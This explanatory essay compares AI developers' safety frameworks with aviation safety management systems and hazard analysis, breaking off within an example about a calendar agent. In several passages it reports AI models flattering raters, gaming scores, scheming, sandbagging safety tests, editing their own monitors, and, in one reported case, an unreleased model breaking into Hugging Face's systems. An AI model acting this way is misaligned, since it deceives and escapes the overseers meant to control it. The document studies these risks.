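# Safety management systems and hazard logs for frontier AI developers

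## What a safety management system is and how an AI model changes over its life

A safety management system is the permanent organisation, procedures and records that a company uses to find, reduce and monitor the dangers of what it makes or runs. Airlines, weapons programmes and chemical plants have them, usually because a regulator or customer requires it. The companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have mostly relied on safety frameworks, which are their own documents setting out how they will assess and limit severe risks. Some researchers, including Feakins, Habli and Morgan in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), want AI developers to adopt more of the safety practices used in these older industries.

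### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards. We will illustrate the terms with an invented warehouse that uses ammonia, a common industrial refrigerant and a poisonous gas, to keep frozen food cold.

A hazard is a potential source of harm, and harm means injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. Ammonia in a pipe is always a hazard, even though on most days it hurts nobody. A hazardous event is an event that can cause harm, such as a forklift hitting the pipe and releasing ammonia into the loading bay.

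Risk is the probability that a harm occurs combined with its severity. The probability depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, how likely the hazardous event is, and how likely they are to avoid or limit the harm. So a gas leak in a loading bay with twenty workers and one exit carries more risk than the same leak in a locked plant room.

A control measure is anything a company puts in place to remove a hazard or to make its harm less likely or less severe. ISO/IEC rank design changes first (a less poisonous refrigerant, or pipes that run where no forklift goes), then guards and protective devices (steel barriers, or a gas detector that closes the valves), and last, information for users, such as signs. Design changes rank first because a safe design tends to stay safe, whereas guards fail or people get round them, and people may not follow instructions.

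Residual risk is the risk left after all this. For example, the detector might fail on the night the pipe cracks. The Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000) warns that residual risk consists of the risk that managers have knowingly accepted and the risk that nobody has identified, which matters a good deal for AI. The warehouse manager can knowingly accept the risk of a detector that fails once in a thousand tests, but not the risk of a bad weld that no one thought to look for.

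A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. For the warehouse, the argument would be that this building, with this much ammonia and this many staff, is safe enough for storing food, and the evidence would be pipe inspections, detector tests and evacuation drills. If the owner doubles the ammonia or puts offices upstairs, the argument no longer covers the building.

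Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, prefers the engineer Nancy Leveson's narrower definition of a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to an accident under worst-case surrounding conditions. Under this definition, the hazard is "ammonia in air that people breathe". The advantage is that a designer can set out to prevent such a state. AI companies instead write about "threat models", which are accounts of how a model could come to cause harm. Feakins and colleagues treat these as roughly the same thing as hazardous events.

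### The four parts and the loop between them

Civil aviation has the clearest published account of what a safety management system contains. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, divides the system into four components (policy, risk management, assurance and promotion) and twelve smaller elements. US law uses the same four components.

The policy part of a safety management system establishes who is responsible for safety. The US rule, eCFR's *Safety Management Systems* (2015), requires an airline to name an accountable executive who controls the operation's money and staff and keeps ultimate responsibility for its safety performance. This executive signs the safety policy, which also sets out how employees report hazards. The airline must also identify which levels of management may accept a risk.

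In risk management, staff describe the system, including its purpose, operating environment and connections to other systems. They identify the hazards, assess the risks and design controls. Before putting a control in place, they must judge whether the risk would be acceptable with that control.

Assurance is checking that continues for as long as the operation does. It includes monitoring, audits, incident investigations and a confidential channel through which employees can report problems without fear of reprisal. Promotion means training people and sharing what the company has learned.

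The loop runs between risk management and assurance, and the FAA's *Safety Management System*, a guide from the US aviation regulator, shows it as two columns of steps with arrows between them. Once managers accept a risk, the system goes into operation and assurance staff monitor it. If they find that someone in the warehouse has unplugged a gas detector, breaking the rules, the remedy is to plug it back in and find out why it happened. If the detector works as designed but is too slow in the cold, the control itself is inadequate. Risk management staff must then reassess the risk, because every earlier judgement that relied on a fast alarm is now in doubt. New systems, revisions to existing ones and new operating procedures start the same analysis. A hazard log, the continually updated record of hazards, measures and decisions, lets risk management and assurance staff work from the same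 facts.

The US rule's requirements vary with the organisation. Charter operators and aircraft manufacturers already in business when the rule widened in 2024 have until May 28, 2027 to comply, and a firm consisting of one pilot does not have to set up a confidential reporting channel. ICAO's *Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2026), which applies from November 26, 2026, extends the international requirement to some operators of remotely piloted aircraft and recommends that governments manage the safety effects of their own changes.

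The US rule requires a company to have a process for deciding what risk is acceptable, but the company defines that process. This does little harm in aviation because detailed design and certification standards also apply. Feakins and colleagues point out that frontier AI has no comparable body of standards from which to derive safety requirements. An AI developer could therefore copy all four parts faithfully and still set itself a lenient standard for acceptable risk.

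### Where the practice came from

Early aircraft designers built an aircraft, flew it until something went wrong, corrected the fault and flew it again, a method that became known as fly-fix-fly. O'Reilly's *The History of System Safety* explains that this method was unsuitable for nuclear weapons and space travel, which had to be safe the first time. The US Air Force kept its Atlas F ballistic missiles in underground silos, and four of the fleet of 71 blew up there during testing within eighteen months of the fleet entering service, according to NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013). The air force had usually blamed accidents on pilots, but these missiles had none, and investigators traced a large share of the losses to faults in design, operations and management. A military standard, MIL-STD-882, followed in the 1960s. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice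 System Safety* (2023), covers hazards from design through to disposal. Britain introduced a formal safety case for the nuclear industry in 1965. In 1988 a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people, and regulations of 1992 made safety cases compulsory for offshore installations.

It is hard to measure whether all this prevents accidents, because nobody can count accidents that did not happen. The Air Force Safety Agency compares two Navy fighters with somewhat similar missions. Up to 1981, the F-4, which had no formal system safety programme, had 9.52 accidents from material failure per 100,000 flight hours. The F-14, whose airframe had such a programme, had 5.77. The agency does not call this proof. The aircraft also differed in technology, contractors and flying conditions, and the F-14, which was newer, might well have done better anyway.

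### The life of a frontier model

The military standard applies from design to disposal, and so should a safety case. Feakins and colleagues complain that safety cases for AI have dealt almost entirely with the decision to release. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. The comparison is a little unfair to AI developers, because engineers specify what a wing will do, whereas many of a model's abilities come out of training without anyone having specified them. Tests on the finished model therefore have to provide more of the evidence. But Feakins and colleagues are right that safety cases should start before the release decision, because some dangers are far easier to deal with early on.

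In planning, the developer chooses the model's design, size and training data, and can still change any of these choices or decide not to build the model. Mistakes made at this stage become much harder to correct once the model is built. For example, a team might pick a design that performs better but makes the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers) harder to read. That would weaken a useful way to monitor the model for the rest of its life.

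In pre-training, the next stage, the model learns to predict text and other data from an enormous collection. The run can take months and produces a set of weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Engineers can filter the data beforehand, for instance to remove material on weapons, and they can stop the run. After it ends, they have no clean way to remove a subject the model has learned. Dangerous knowledge can get past the filters because nobody can inspect a collection of that size by hand, and an outsider may have planted text in it to create a hidden weakness. The model may also gain abilities that no one forecast.

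Further training turns this raw model into a product. Developers show it examples of good answers, train it towards answers that human raters prefer, and have it practise tasks that a program can score. At this stage they can still change a great deal about how it behaves, including what it refuses, how it handles instructions, and how honest it is about its own mistakes. They can also teach it the wrong thing. A model trained on people's ratings may learn to flatter the raters, and one trained on automatic scores may learn to exploit errors in the scoring. In one encouraging result, Feakins and colleagues report that OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research cut scheming (a model covertly pursuing aims of its own) from over 10% to under 1% by training models to reason about written safety rules before acting. If a model has millions of users, even a rate just under 1% means many instances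 of scheming, so somebody has to decide whether to accept that rate.

Internal deployment often begins before the public knows about the model. Employees use it to write code and run experiments, sometimes with fewer filters than customers will get. The company can retrain the model and restrict who uses it and which systems it can access. The risks are similar to those of giving a new employee a powerful account, except that the model works faster and in many copies. It might delete data, leak secrets or tamper with the code of its successor. A safety review that starts at public release is too late to prevent such harm during internal use.

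At release, the developer decides who gets access to the model, which tools come with it and which filters apply. The largest decision is whether to publish the weights. If the developer keeps them on its own servers, it can block an account or withdraw the model. If it publishes them, anyone can retrain the model to remove its refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Either way, some people will try to break the model's safeguards, and customers will build the model into products that the developer never sees.

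Developers later retrain the model, replace filters, rewrite its standing instructions, connect it to new tools or let it use more computing power on each answer. The risk can go up even if the weights stay the same. A model that could only write code becomes a different product once it can also run the code, and the old test results do not describe it. Even a safety fix can do harm, which is why ISO and IEC caution against measures that reduce one risk and create another. For example, a stricter filter against questions about poisons might turn away a parent whose child has just swallowed bleach.

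Retiring a model ends most of the danger it poses, but the developer still has to decide how much notice to give, whether to keep the weights and how to guard them against theft. Customers may switch in a hurry to a successor that behaves differently inside their products. Published or stolen copies keep running. The company can also lose its record of known hazards when the team breaks up, although the next model will probably share many of them.

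The stages overlap in practice. A developer may be selling one model while its staff use the successor and a third model is in pre-training.

### Three differences that matter for borrowing

Industries handle safety differently, and Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, tried to identify which properties of a system make one approach fit better than another. Three properties of frontier models are especially relevant to that choice.

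A general-purpose model has no fixed use. The procedure that ISO/IEC recommend begins by identifying the likely users, the intended use and the "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning misuse that results from readily predictable human behaviour. An analyst can write these down for an ammonia plant in an afternoon. For a model that drafts contracts, tutors children and writes software, the list has no natural end, and some of the misuse comes from clever people who try to be unpredictable. Dobbe connects this with Leveson's finding that nearly all serious accidents involving software stem from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. Leveson says the worst problems arise when no one clearly understands what the software should do or what it must not do. Dobbe concludes that large language models are unsafe by design because they are so flexible and it is so hard to set reasonable safety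 requirements for them. That seems too strong, since a developer can state at least some things that a model must never do, such as help someone make a nerve agent, although a list of prohibitions covers much less than a specification.

The failures of these models are also poorly understood. Engineers know why pipes corrode and can estimate how fast, but no one can yet read a model's weights and reliably predict which requests will make it misbehave. Developers therefore depend on tests, which cover only the situations someone thought of. Feakins and colleagues expect that formal methods, which prove mathematically that a system meets its specification, will be hard to apply to networks this complex. They also note that it is still unclear which hazardous events developers should look for. In the Air Force handbook's terms, the unidentified part of the residual risk is probably large, but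 its size is unknown.

Finally, the product changes every few weeks, whereas an airliner design stays in service for decades and its maker alters it through formal approvals. The aviation loop is designed for companies that have time to complete it between revisions. AI developers often don't, which makes change control (reviewing each change for its effect on safety before it is made) both harder and more necessary. Slow drift is also a danger, because fifteen small updates in a year, each harmless compared with the version before it, can take a model a long way from the version that the safety case describes. Dobbe cites the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who found that systems tend to migrate towards higher risk and that their defences are likely to decay when the pressure to save money dominates.

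## What AI companies' safety frameworks commit them to

An airline setting up a safety management system first writes a policy, names the executive responsible for it and states which operations it covers. AI companies do the equivalent in their safety frameworks, most of which follow a similar pattern. The company chooses a few kinds of catastrophe that a model might cause or help someone cause, such as an attack with a biological weapon. For each, it sets capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which the danger becomes serious, and tests its models against them. It promises to strengthen its safeguards if a model crosses a threshold. The company writes these terms itself and can change them.

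### How the frameworks began

The idea of a safety framework came from METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the idea to 2023. Anthropic published the first such policy in September of that year. Its central promise, as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) restates it, was not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safety and security measures would keep the risks below acceptable levels. Anthropic grouped these measures into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required controls. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind announced its framework on 17 May 2024 in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024).

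A few days later, at a government summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments were voluntary and let each company choose its own thresholds.

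In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own safety policy and found several lapses, which Anthropic (2026) lists in its log of policy updates. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as prompting it to reason step by step. In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that the lapses had posed little risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance.

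Version 2.0 of the policy, published that month, extended the testing interval from three months to six. It also replaced tests fixed in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from the thresholds. A first set of rules will always contain mistakes, and few companies publish their own lapses. But Anthropic dealt with most of these lapses by changing the rule, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether such a change corrects the rule or relaxes it.

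### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic replaced its entire *Responsible Scaling Policy* with version 3.0 in February 2026. Version 3.4 (Anthropic, 2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and keeps the same structure.

The old policy committed Anthropic to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argues that what matters to society is the total risk from all developers. If one careful company paused to build better safeguards while several careless ones continued, the careless companies would still pose a danger and would set the pace of development. The careful company could no longer do safety research on the most capable models, and the world could end up less safe than if it had continued. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

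For each capability threshold, the policy therefore lists the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do, and separately lists those it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic will promote the industry-wide measures but does not promise to adopt them on its own.

For models that could help someone with a basic science degree make a known chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic's own commitments are close to what it recommends for the industry. It will keep its existing protections at least as strong as they are now, including filters on conversations and controls against theft of the model's weights, and it expects to meet its industry recommendation.

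The gap is much wider for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic thinks a developer of such a model should make a strong argument that neither its own staff nor even a team backed by a leading state could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe, and that the model itself is unlikely to cause one. Anthropic itself plans to fund unconventional security research, keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for problems, systematically assess its models' behaviour, and train its internal testers to find more weaknesses in its safeguards than outside bug bounty participants do. It could complete all of these projects and still be unable to make the argument it recommends.

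The rewrite also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of goals for security, alignment (making models behave as intended), safeguards and policy. Anthropic says it will grade itself on these goals, but that they are not hard commitments. It also says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it has failed to reach it. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had met two goals by launching the security research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Both are useful, but outsiders can't judge from them how far the risk has fallen.

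The other addition was the Risk Report, a recurring assessment of the company's deployed models. The older policy had no document that covered all of them together. For each threat model, Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. This is close to what safety engineers call residual risk assessment. If Anthropic considers a model dangerous in absolute terms, it must say so even if other companies' models are just as dangerous.

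An appendix to Anthropic's framework still contains some conditional promises to delay development. If Anthropic has a model that could automate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily wait. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to know whether these conditions hold.

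### The dispute over the rewrite

The case against the rewrite is that other people had relied on the old promise. Employees may have joined Anthropic because of it, and legislators may have thought strict rules less urgent because the companies had already committed themselves. A promise to stop is mainly useful when stopping would put the company at a disadvantage. Anthropic withdrew this one before the situation it feared had arisen, which suggests that it could also withdraw its remaining promises when keeping them becomes a burden.

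In Anthropic's defence, outsiders plan around a company's promises, so a modest promise it keeps is better than a stronger one it would break under pressure. The new policy is also more candid about what Anthropic will probably do. An April 2026 amendment made explicit that Anthropic may still pause whenever it thinks fit, but this does not commit Anthropic to anything outsiders could hold it to.

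The collective-action argument is sound if its premises are true, but one premise is that the company considering a pause is more careful than its rivals. Most developers probably believe that about themselves. If they all reason this way, each will continue because the others do, even if all of them would prefer to stop. Anthropic responds that governments or independent bodies should decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether it is good enough. That would solve the problem, but until it happens, each company can use the collective-action argument to justify continuing.

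The thresholds have also changed. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed its older threshold for AI research. Since then it has redefined the threshold for automated research twice. In April it specified that a doubling in the rate of AI progress would count, but a doubling in researchers' productivity would not. In July it added that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools merely keep progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed, because progress sustained this way need not speed up. Each change is reasonable, and Anthropic admits that it has found the threshold hard to define. But if a company redefines a limit while its models are approaching it, outsiders cannot know in advance what will trigger it.

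### Who is responsible at Anthropic

Anthropic's policy lists six duties for one post, the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer proposes changes to the policy, approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, and checks major contracts against the policy. The officer also oversees how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work has enough resources. The other two duties are to receive reports of possible breaches and to decide what the policy means where it is unclear.

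Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the closest equivalent in the three main frameworks to aviation's accountable executive, who controls the operation's money and staff. The officer ensures that the work has enough resources but shares the final decision on risk with the chief executive, who would normally control the budget.

The officer also interprets the rules and hears complaints that someone has broken them, which could create a conflict of interest if the complaint is about the officer. Anthropic therefore lets staff report anonymously, or to an executive who does not work under the officer. If the report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board receives quarterly updates on reports, and Anthropic promises to protect people who make reports from retaliation. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current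 or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model has High biological capability if it could give a novice real help in making a known threat. It has Critical capability if it could help an expert create a dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process using laboratory equipment without a human.

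OpenAI may not release a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, which is a firmer commitment than anything in Anthropic's current policy. However, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the document, objects that OpenAI does not state how confident it must be that safeguards work, and concludes that the framework is not much of a commitment. The objection is a good one, because two people could read the same test results and disagree in good faith about whether the risk is "sufficiently" small.

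OpenAI first applied the Critical rule in 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August, it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused some training for two weeks and put a longer hold on its largest planned run. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release.

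The framework clearly affected what OpenAI did, since the company delayed both the training and the release of a valuable model. But some training and testing of Astra continued throughout, under tighter controls. OpenAI could reply that it had specified those controls, and that in August it only suspected the model was Critical. An outsider cannot judge that reply, because the 2025 document does not describe what a Critical standard would contain. OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. But it rated Astra Critical two weeks after announcing that a revision was still to come.

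A problem with what the framework covers emerged in the same weeks. During a test, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model, and that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. The framework applies mainly to models about to go into use. It covers a model still in development only if OpenAI's forecasts suggest a severe risk, so a forecast that is too low leaves the model uncovered. An airline's safety management system, by contrast, covers every flight, including those that look routine.

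OpenAI has since widened its monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and testing in which models at or above a certain capability level use tools. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

Another gap comes from how OpenAI chooses which dangers to track. Each must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Requiring dangers to be measurable leaves out those for which no one yet has a good test, such as a model's ability to act alone for long periods, deliberately do badly in safety tests, or undermine its safeguards. In aviation, the lack of a test would be a reason to investigate a hazard harder. OpenAI lists these abilities as subjects for research, and asks for some safeguards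 against them in models that have already crossed another threshold.

In May 2026 OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with new laws in California and the European Union. According to OpenAI (2026), the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. The newer document sets a much lower threshold for severity, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident. It also covers loss of control over a model and harmful manipulation, although OpenAI had moved persuasion out of the Preparedness Framework a year earlier. Unlike the older framework, it describes a plan for responding to safety incidents, from detecting them to finding the root cause.

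Responsibility at OpenAI is more spread out than at Anthropic. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The leadership can also decide without the group. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, the staff who do the underlying work, in July. OpenAI replied that the team remains.

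### Google's framework

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) comes closest to the language of safety engineering. It divides the work into identifying risks, assessing them without safeguards, applying safeguards, assessing the remaining risk, and deciding whether to accept it. It covers misuse for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, as well as models that speed up AI research or escape human control.

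Google's framework sets Critical Capability Levels for abilities that could lead to severe harm. This version adds Tracked Capability Levels for lower levels of ability that could lead to significant harm. A model reaches one of these tracked levels when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out its seriously undermining human control. Google will then periodically assess the risk from the model, including from high-risk uses inside the company. A lower threshold gives an organisation some practice before the potential harm is severe, much as an airline learns from minor incidents.

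Companies give less attention to internal use where the danger is misuse. Google requires safeguards against misuse only for external deployment, reasoning that background checks and access restrictions already address the risk from its own staff. That may be true today, but it depends on Google's judgement of how much damage one employee could do with an unrestricted model, and the potential damage increases with each generation of models.

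The framework is weakest on assigning responsibility. One paragraph states that Google has a comprehensive governance structure with clearly allocated duties, but does not identify any of the people or bodies involved. Elsewhere, "the appropriate governance function" decides whether a risk is acceptable. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, welcomes the new thresholds and stronger security but calls the governance section thin, and notes that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. As a large company, Google very likely has such a structure, but an employee with a concern about a model could not find out from the framework whom to tell.

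### What the other companies have published, and a clause they share

METR counts twelve developers with published policies: the three above, plus Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and xAI. The companies borrow from each other. OpenAI credits Meta's framework with helping shape its five criteria for tracking a danger, and notes that its own reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. This spreads good ideas quickly, but it can also spread omissions, because a company that checks its draft against its competitors' frameworks will not notice what they have all left out.

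Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make their safeguards depend on their competitors. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it must rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Google may count a risk as acceptable partly because other public models are as capable and less protected. For models that could automate the work of its AI researchers, Google recommends very strong security but says the whole field must adopt it.

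This makes some sense, because if anyone can download a model that gives the same dangerous help, a strict filter on another model prevents little harm. But the least careful developer then influences the standard for everyone else. Aviation avoids this because the regulator sets a minimum standard that does not fall when one airline lowers its own.

### The frameworks against the four parts of a safety management system

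The table compares the published frameworks with the main elements of the four parts of an aviation safety management system. "Partial" means the company covers only some of the element or describes it vaguely.

| Element | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy:** one named post answers for safety | Present: Responsible Scaling Officer, with the chief executive | Partial: a group advises and the leadership decides | Absent: no post or body identified |
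| **Policy:** the system covers the product's dangers, large and small | Partial: catastrophic risks only | Partial: severe risks only | Partial: significant and severe risks in chosen areas |
| **Risk management:** staff identify hazards and assess risks | Partial: listed threat models | Partial: tracked categories | Partial: chosen areas, with a full sequence of steps |
| **Risk management:** risk must be acceptable before use | Partial: Anthropic may proceed if it finds the benefits justify the risk | Present for High and Critical models | Partial: few conditions on internal use |
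| **Assurance:** monitoring and incident investigation | Partial: monitoring, but no incident procedure | Present: incident response plan | Partial: monitoring, but no detailed procedure |
| **Assurance:** checks that staff follow the rules | Present: internal reviews and a roughly yearly outside review | Partial: yearly assessment by the company | Partial: yearly review by the company |
| **Assurance:** a channel for staff to report breaches | Present | Present | Absent |
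| **Promotion:** training staff and sharing lessons | Partial: staff see Risk Reports | Partial: security training, and summaries on request | Partial: a brief mention |

The companies may do more in private than they publish, so "absent" in the table describes the document and not necessarily the company. The frameworks are most detailed on when a model becomes dangerous, because the companies built them around that question. They cover the everyday running of a safety organisation in much less detail. For example, none of them sets out what training an engineer needs before changing a filter, whereas an airline would have to train its mechanics for comparable work.

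The frameworks' focus on catastrophic harms is reasonable, but it may lead companies to miss early warnings, because small failures are often the first sign of large ones. Companies handle less severe harms under separate rules, such as Anthropic's usage policy. If a model ignores an instruction and deletes a customer's files, the loss is minor, but the incident shows that the model will exceed its authority. If one team handles customer complaints and another handles catastrophic risk, someone has to make sure that the second team learns of such incidents.

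### How the frameworks score, and whether the yardstick is fair

SaferAI, a French non-profit, has tried to measure the gap. Its researchers first proposed their own framework in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). Under this proposal, a company states how much risk it will tolerate, preferably as a number, such as the highest acceptable yearly probability of a given harm. It then turns that number into pairs of measurable conditions: a level of capability in a test, and how well the safeguards must perform once a model reaches that level. In an invented example, a model that solves 70% of a set of expert virology problems might need filters that stop 99% of attempts to misuse it. The method shows why a safeguard is strong enough, which a capability threshold alone does not.

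In December 2025 Stelling, Murray and colleagues, also of SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they govern the process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Nearly all the companies lacked numerical limits on acceptable risk, capability thresholds at which they would pause development, and a systematic way to look for unknown risks. The scores predate Anthropic's rewrite and Google's latest version, and SaferAI was partly grading the companies against its own idea of good practice. The exact percentages therefore matter less than the three gaps, which anyone can check in the frameworks.

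One objection is that it is unfair to judge a young industry by the standards of old ones. Aviation has decades of accident records from which to estimate how often a part will fail. Nobody has comparable data on AI-assisted bioweapons, so putting a number on the yearly risk might only make a guess look more precise than it is. Anthropic argues that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which safeguards will be enough. Google likewise expects its assessments to involve some subjective judgement because the science is still developing.

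The objection is reasonable against the demand for numbers, but weaker against the other demands. Some of the older practices began with new technology. The US Air Force, for example, applied system safety to its missiles without first collecting decades of data. Stelling and colleagues also made a comparison that does not depend on other industries. They calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice from the twelve frameworks on each criterion would score 52%, compared with the highest actual score of 35%. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from omitting practices that at least one AI company already follows. Google, for instance, could name the body that accepts its risks, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, without any advance in the science.

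## Finding the hazards

AI companies' safety frameworks start from a few catastrophes that their writers already had in mind. Safety engineers first decide what the system consists of and list the ways it could do harm. They then enter the hazards in a log and decide which matter most. If a hazard is missing from the list, nobody designs a control measure for it.

### Drawing the boundary

The system to be analysed includes more than the model. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), the manual for a method described below, recommends drawing the system boundary around whatever the designers have some control over. The designers of a nuclear plant can control whether it releases radioactive material, but not the wind, and perhaps not the distance to the nearest town. The release is therefore the hazard, and the wind is part of the environment. Analysts then assume the worst environment,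 with the wind blowing towards the town.

The boundary of the system being analysed includes what the AI developer controls, such as the model's weights and standing instructions, the filters and monitors, the tools the model can call, and the staff who review its work and can shut it down. Members of the public who use the model are outside the boundary, but the checks on their accounts and the warnings they see are inside. Users who are the company's own engineers are also inside. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied an internal coding agent (a model that writes and runs code with little supervision) and drew the boundary around the whole company. This makes sense because an agent that can edit the company's code may also be able to edit the tests and monitors meant to check it.

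The boundary is harder to draw when customers build the model into their own products. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that there is no standard way to list who depends on whom, so hazards are missed where one company's work meets another's. For example, a developer may assume that a hospital's software checks the doses a model suggests, while the hospital assumes that the model has already checked them. It helps to write down what each side expects the other to do at every connection that crosses the boundary.

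### A first list, and a search part by part

A team usually starts by drawing up a preliminary hazard list early in the design, when there is little to test. AcqNotes' *Element 2 Identify and Document Hazards*, a guide for people who work on US defence purchases, says the team should examine the hardware, the software, the interfaces between people and machines, the intended use and the operating environment. The team also looks at accident records, what users know and can do, and lessons from similar older systems.

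The entries are broad. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives an example list for an AI system that allocates healthcare and welfare, which includes biased historical records that lead to discriminatory decisions and personal data held in one place that could leak all at once. Even an entry this vague can change a design, since the team might decide to store the data in several places.

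Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) is more detailed. Engineers break the system into components and record how each could fail, why, what would follow and what would catch the failure. For a filter that screens questions about dangerous viruses, one entry might be that it passes a question written in Welsh because its training data contained little Welsh. The model would then answer, and the only other check would be a review of sampled conversations the next day. In a related method, the Hazard and Operability Study (HAZOP), a team applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a process. Applying "more" to an agent's output might lead the team to consider what happens if the agent produces code faster than anyone can review it.

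These methods work well for parts with a clear function, but they are weaker on accidents in which every part performed its function. In one case from the *STPA Handbook*, brake pedals kept breaking in a flight simulator but not in the real aircraft. The simulator did not reproduce the small dip of the nose as an aircraft stops, so pilots braked longer and harder than necessary. An engineer who looked only at the pedals would have ordered stronger ones. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes a spacecraft whose software worked as designed but switched off the thruster in mid-air because it wrongly registered a landing.

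### STPA on a calendar agent

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is meant to find this kind of accident. Analysts treat the system as a set of controllers, which can be people, teams, programs or AI models. Each controller gives commands, receives feedback and relies on a picture of what it controls, so a sensible command can do harm if that picture is wrong.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with no attacker. An office agent that can list events, change an event and send email resolves clashes in a calendar. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at noon, when they already have a meeting with a colleague, Bob. The agent asks whether to move the meeting to three o'clock, the user agrees, and the agent's email to colleagues reveals the reason for the move. The paper adapts parts of STPA to this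 agent. All four steps in the *STPA Handbook* could apply to it as follows.

The first step is to identify losses and hazards. Analysts ask what each affected group values and turn the answers into losses. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. Bob values timely notice, so another is a wasted journey. The analysts then write the hazards, in Leveson's narrower sense of the word, as states of the system, such as "an email about a meeting contains private details that its reader should not see".

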